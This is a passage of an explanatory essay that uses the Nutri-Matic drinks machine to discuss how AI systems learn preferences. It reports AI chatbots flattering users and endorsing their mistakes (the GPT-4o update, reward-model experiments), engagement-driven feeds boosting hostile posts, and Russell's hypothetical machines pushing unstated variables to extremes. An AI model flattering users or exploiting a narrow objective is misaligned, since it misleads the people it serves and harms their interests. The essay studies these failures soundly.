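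More training wouldn't produce the missing tea either. In the idealized method that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With the scores above, a machine that started out serving tea one time in ten would serve it 45% of the time at β = 1 and 86% at β = 2. A machine that never served tea would stay at zero unless somebody first showed it some tea. Developers do the equivalent by training a model on examples of good answers before the scoring begins, a step described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that went wrong.

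### Approval

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so we can't tell from this episode whether they would have caused the problem alone. The decision to launch is more revealing, because some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with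 the users who had liked it in a small trial. It later called this the wrong decision.

Experiments suggest that people approve of flattery. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models' answers supported the writer 51% of the time on average. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who got the sycophantic one were surer afterward that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

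Reward models can learn this preference. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. With more candidates, agreement with the mistake became more common on the questions where the scores favoured it and rarer on the others. The prompts were artificial, so the 30–40% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

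Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that risked leading users to false beliefs, value judgements that weren't their own, or actions that went against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than usual. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but a rating given on the spot would miss that regret.

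### Behaviour

Social media feeds are closer to the Nutri-Matic's scan, because they mostly don't ask people what they want. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger for two minutes or engage in one of several other ways. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the ranking's results with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

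Users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than those in the plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranking switched on, which was how the company measured its success.

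A newer study suggests one reason for the mismatch. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their values and compared the answers with their feeds from autumn 2024. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Replies seem to be largely responsible. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often reply to posts that annoy them, and the system counted those replies as engagement. X's former head of product said in August 2026 that this was no longer true. He said the company had changed how it predicts replies in order to favour friends' posts, and that the change had cut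 such material by an order of magnitude.

This is the nearest real counterpart to the way the Nutri-Matic answers a complaint with a line meant for a satisfied customer. But the Nutri-Matic would have given Arthur the same seventh cup whether he shouted at it or thanked it, while X's system responded to the complaint by sending more of whatever had provoked it.

Relying on what people say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated wishes, the selection became less angry and hostile. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*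 (2026), a study of young adults, also judged a feed as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of views. A machine that only collected ratings of individual posts would miss these judgments.

### Asking what the user means

A chatbot can also ask users what they want. Ordinary training discourages this because it scores each reply separately, and a question looks worse than an answer until the user has replied to it. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had another language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. They then scored the whole exchange on whether the task succeeded, how engaging the conversation was and how much text the user had to read and write. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The trained model checks with the user first, whereas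 the untrained one converts everything to lower case and removes common words without being asked.

In a trial, 201 people wrote documents with help from one of these assistants. Compared with the same model without the training, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Wu and colleagues also tried instructing the untrained model to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

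On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, against 15% for GPT-4o. It also asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear ones, against 4%. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often assistants ask in late 2026. Any assistant still has to clarify ambiguous requests without questioning too many clear ones, and a drinks machine that wanted to discuss every order would soon be as tiresome as the Nutri-Matic.

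When the Nutri-Matic finally checks what Arthur means, it asks only about the drink, not how long he is willing to wait or what else he might need the ship's computer for.

### What a request leaves out

In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives an example similar to Arthur's situation. A person who asks someone to fetch a cup of coffee, he says, doesn't mean that it should become their "life's mission", or that they should kill everybody else in Starbucks to get it before closing time. A human helper takes into account the other things people care about, while a machine with a fixed objective acts only on what somebody wrote into it.

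Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because there is always another to add. Russell imagines telling a machine to reverse ocean acidification, which it does with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. The designers then tell it to protect the oxygen, and it poisons the fish. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) describes the general problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the rest to extreme values.

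The Heart of Gold fits this well. The request is only for tea, which leaves out variables such as the ship's drives and force-field, and the computer neglects both even though nobody aboard wants to be defenceless.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to check. Quanta Magazine explains it with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. The robot thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking her first is worth 18 on average, because she will say yes if the booking is good for her (a 60% chance, with an average value of 30) and no if it is bad. Asking is better unless the robot is already certain what she would say.

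This relies on Harriet knowing whether she would like the room. Arthur did not know the Vogons were coming, so if Eddie had asked him whether to spend a few minutes using all the circuits to make tea, he might well have said yes. Ford or Zaphod could have given a better answer, so a careful machine would also have to work out whom to ask.

### Arthur's prompt and the reasons behind it

In the blog post *Prompt Engineering at the End of the Universe*, Breunig (2024) calls Arthur's speech one of the best examples of prompt engineering in science fiction. The comparison holds because Arthur can't alter the machine, so he gives it more background in ordinary language until its output changes. Rejecting six cups had not changed it. A chatbot user does much the same, typically changing the current conversation without retraining the model. But the user wouldn't need to explain India or the East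 India Company, because the word "tea" would be enough, though he might still need to mention that he was in a hurry.

Arthur's lecture is more useful for illustrating an objection to preference learning as a whole. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out too much to be the target for AI systems. People choose things for reasons, and they think about those reasons with concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as kindness or good manners. A score of 2 for tea contains none of this, so a machine couldn't use it to work out whether Arthur would rather have coffee in a china cup or tea in a plastic one. Further comparisons could settle that case, but a machine that understood why he wanted tea could settle many cases it had never tested.

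They also object to how such models treat mistakes. A standard assumption is that the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is how good the person expects the result to be and β is how reliably they choose the best option. With two drinks and β = 1, this gives the formula above. Under this assumption, poor choices are random slips, but psychologists have found that people err in consistent directions, for example by fearing losses too much. If a machine mistakes a consistent error for a preference, it will repeat the error when it chooses for the person.

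Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an AI system meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects. Here those people would include Ford, Trillian and Zaphod as well as Arthur. A good steward would stop making tea when the ship came under attack, without asking what anyone wanted to drink. The difficulty is deciding who sets the standards. The Nutri-Matic arguably has one already, "nutrition and pleasure", but there is no sign that its manufacturer consulted any drinkers about it.

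Russell could reply that his idea of a preference isn't thin, because he means a person's ranking of all possible futures, including everything that matters to them. Arthur's ranking surely puts survival above tea. But nobody could write such a ranking down, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have a complete one, since some values may not be comparable. Russell concedes that his own has gaps. For example, he doesn't know whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. In that case, a taste-bud scan like the Nutri-Matic's might be more useful than asking him.

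### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison is weakest on feedback. Sycophantic chatbots go wrong by following people's reactions too closely, while the Nutri-Matic ignores them. A sycophantic drinks machine would have agreed with Arthur that the liquid was filthy. OpenAI suspects that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to its chatbot's sycophancy, but the same ratings would have improved the Nutri-Matic. Arthur had in effect given it six thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes usually mean that something went wrong.

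It is debatable whether the Nutri-Matic learns preferences. It measures Arthur and serves him a drink, but nothing that happens afterwards affects the next cup, so its fault seems to be that it measures without learning. A chatbot's underlying model also usually stays fixed during a conversation, but it still receives the earlier messages as input, so a user who rejected the same answer six times would normally get a different one.

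The machine's lack of information about tea is also dated. Present-day language models can describe tea and how the English take it, and they can usually infer obvious unstated preferences, such as that a person who asks for tea also wants to stay alive. They still have difficulty inferring preferences that are neither stated nor obvious, such as how much money or time a task is worth.

Conflicting wants are harder still, and the cabin scene hardly touches on them because Arthur is one man who wants one thing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI mentions 500 million weekly users and concedes that "a single default can't capture every preference". Tailoring answers to each person, as the Nutri-Matic's makers promise to do with drinks, doesn't remove the problem, because one person's wants also conflict. The same user may send an angry reply and later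 wish he had gone to bed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, with passing urges at one level and goals, identity and values at others.

People's preferences also change, partly because of what they are given. A passenger who drank nothing but the Nutri-Matic's liquid for ten years might grow fond of it, as many people do of bitter tea, and the machine would then be serving him what he liked. Russell counts this as a failure, since a system told to satisfy people's preferences can succeed by altering them, but he admits he has no good rule for telling harmful changes from education. Kanwal and Tran suggest asking, among other things, whether the person would endorse the change on reflection, and Arthur, after six cups of the liquid, probably would not endorse coming to like it.
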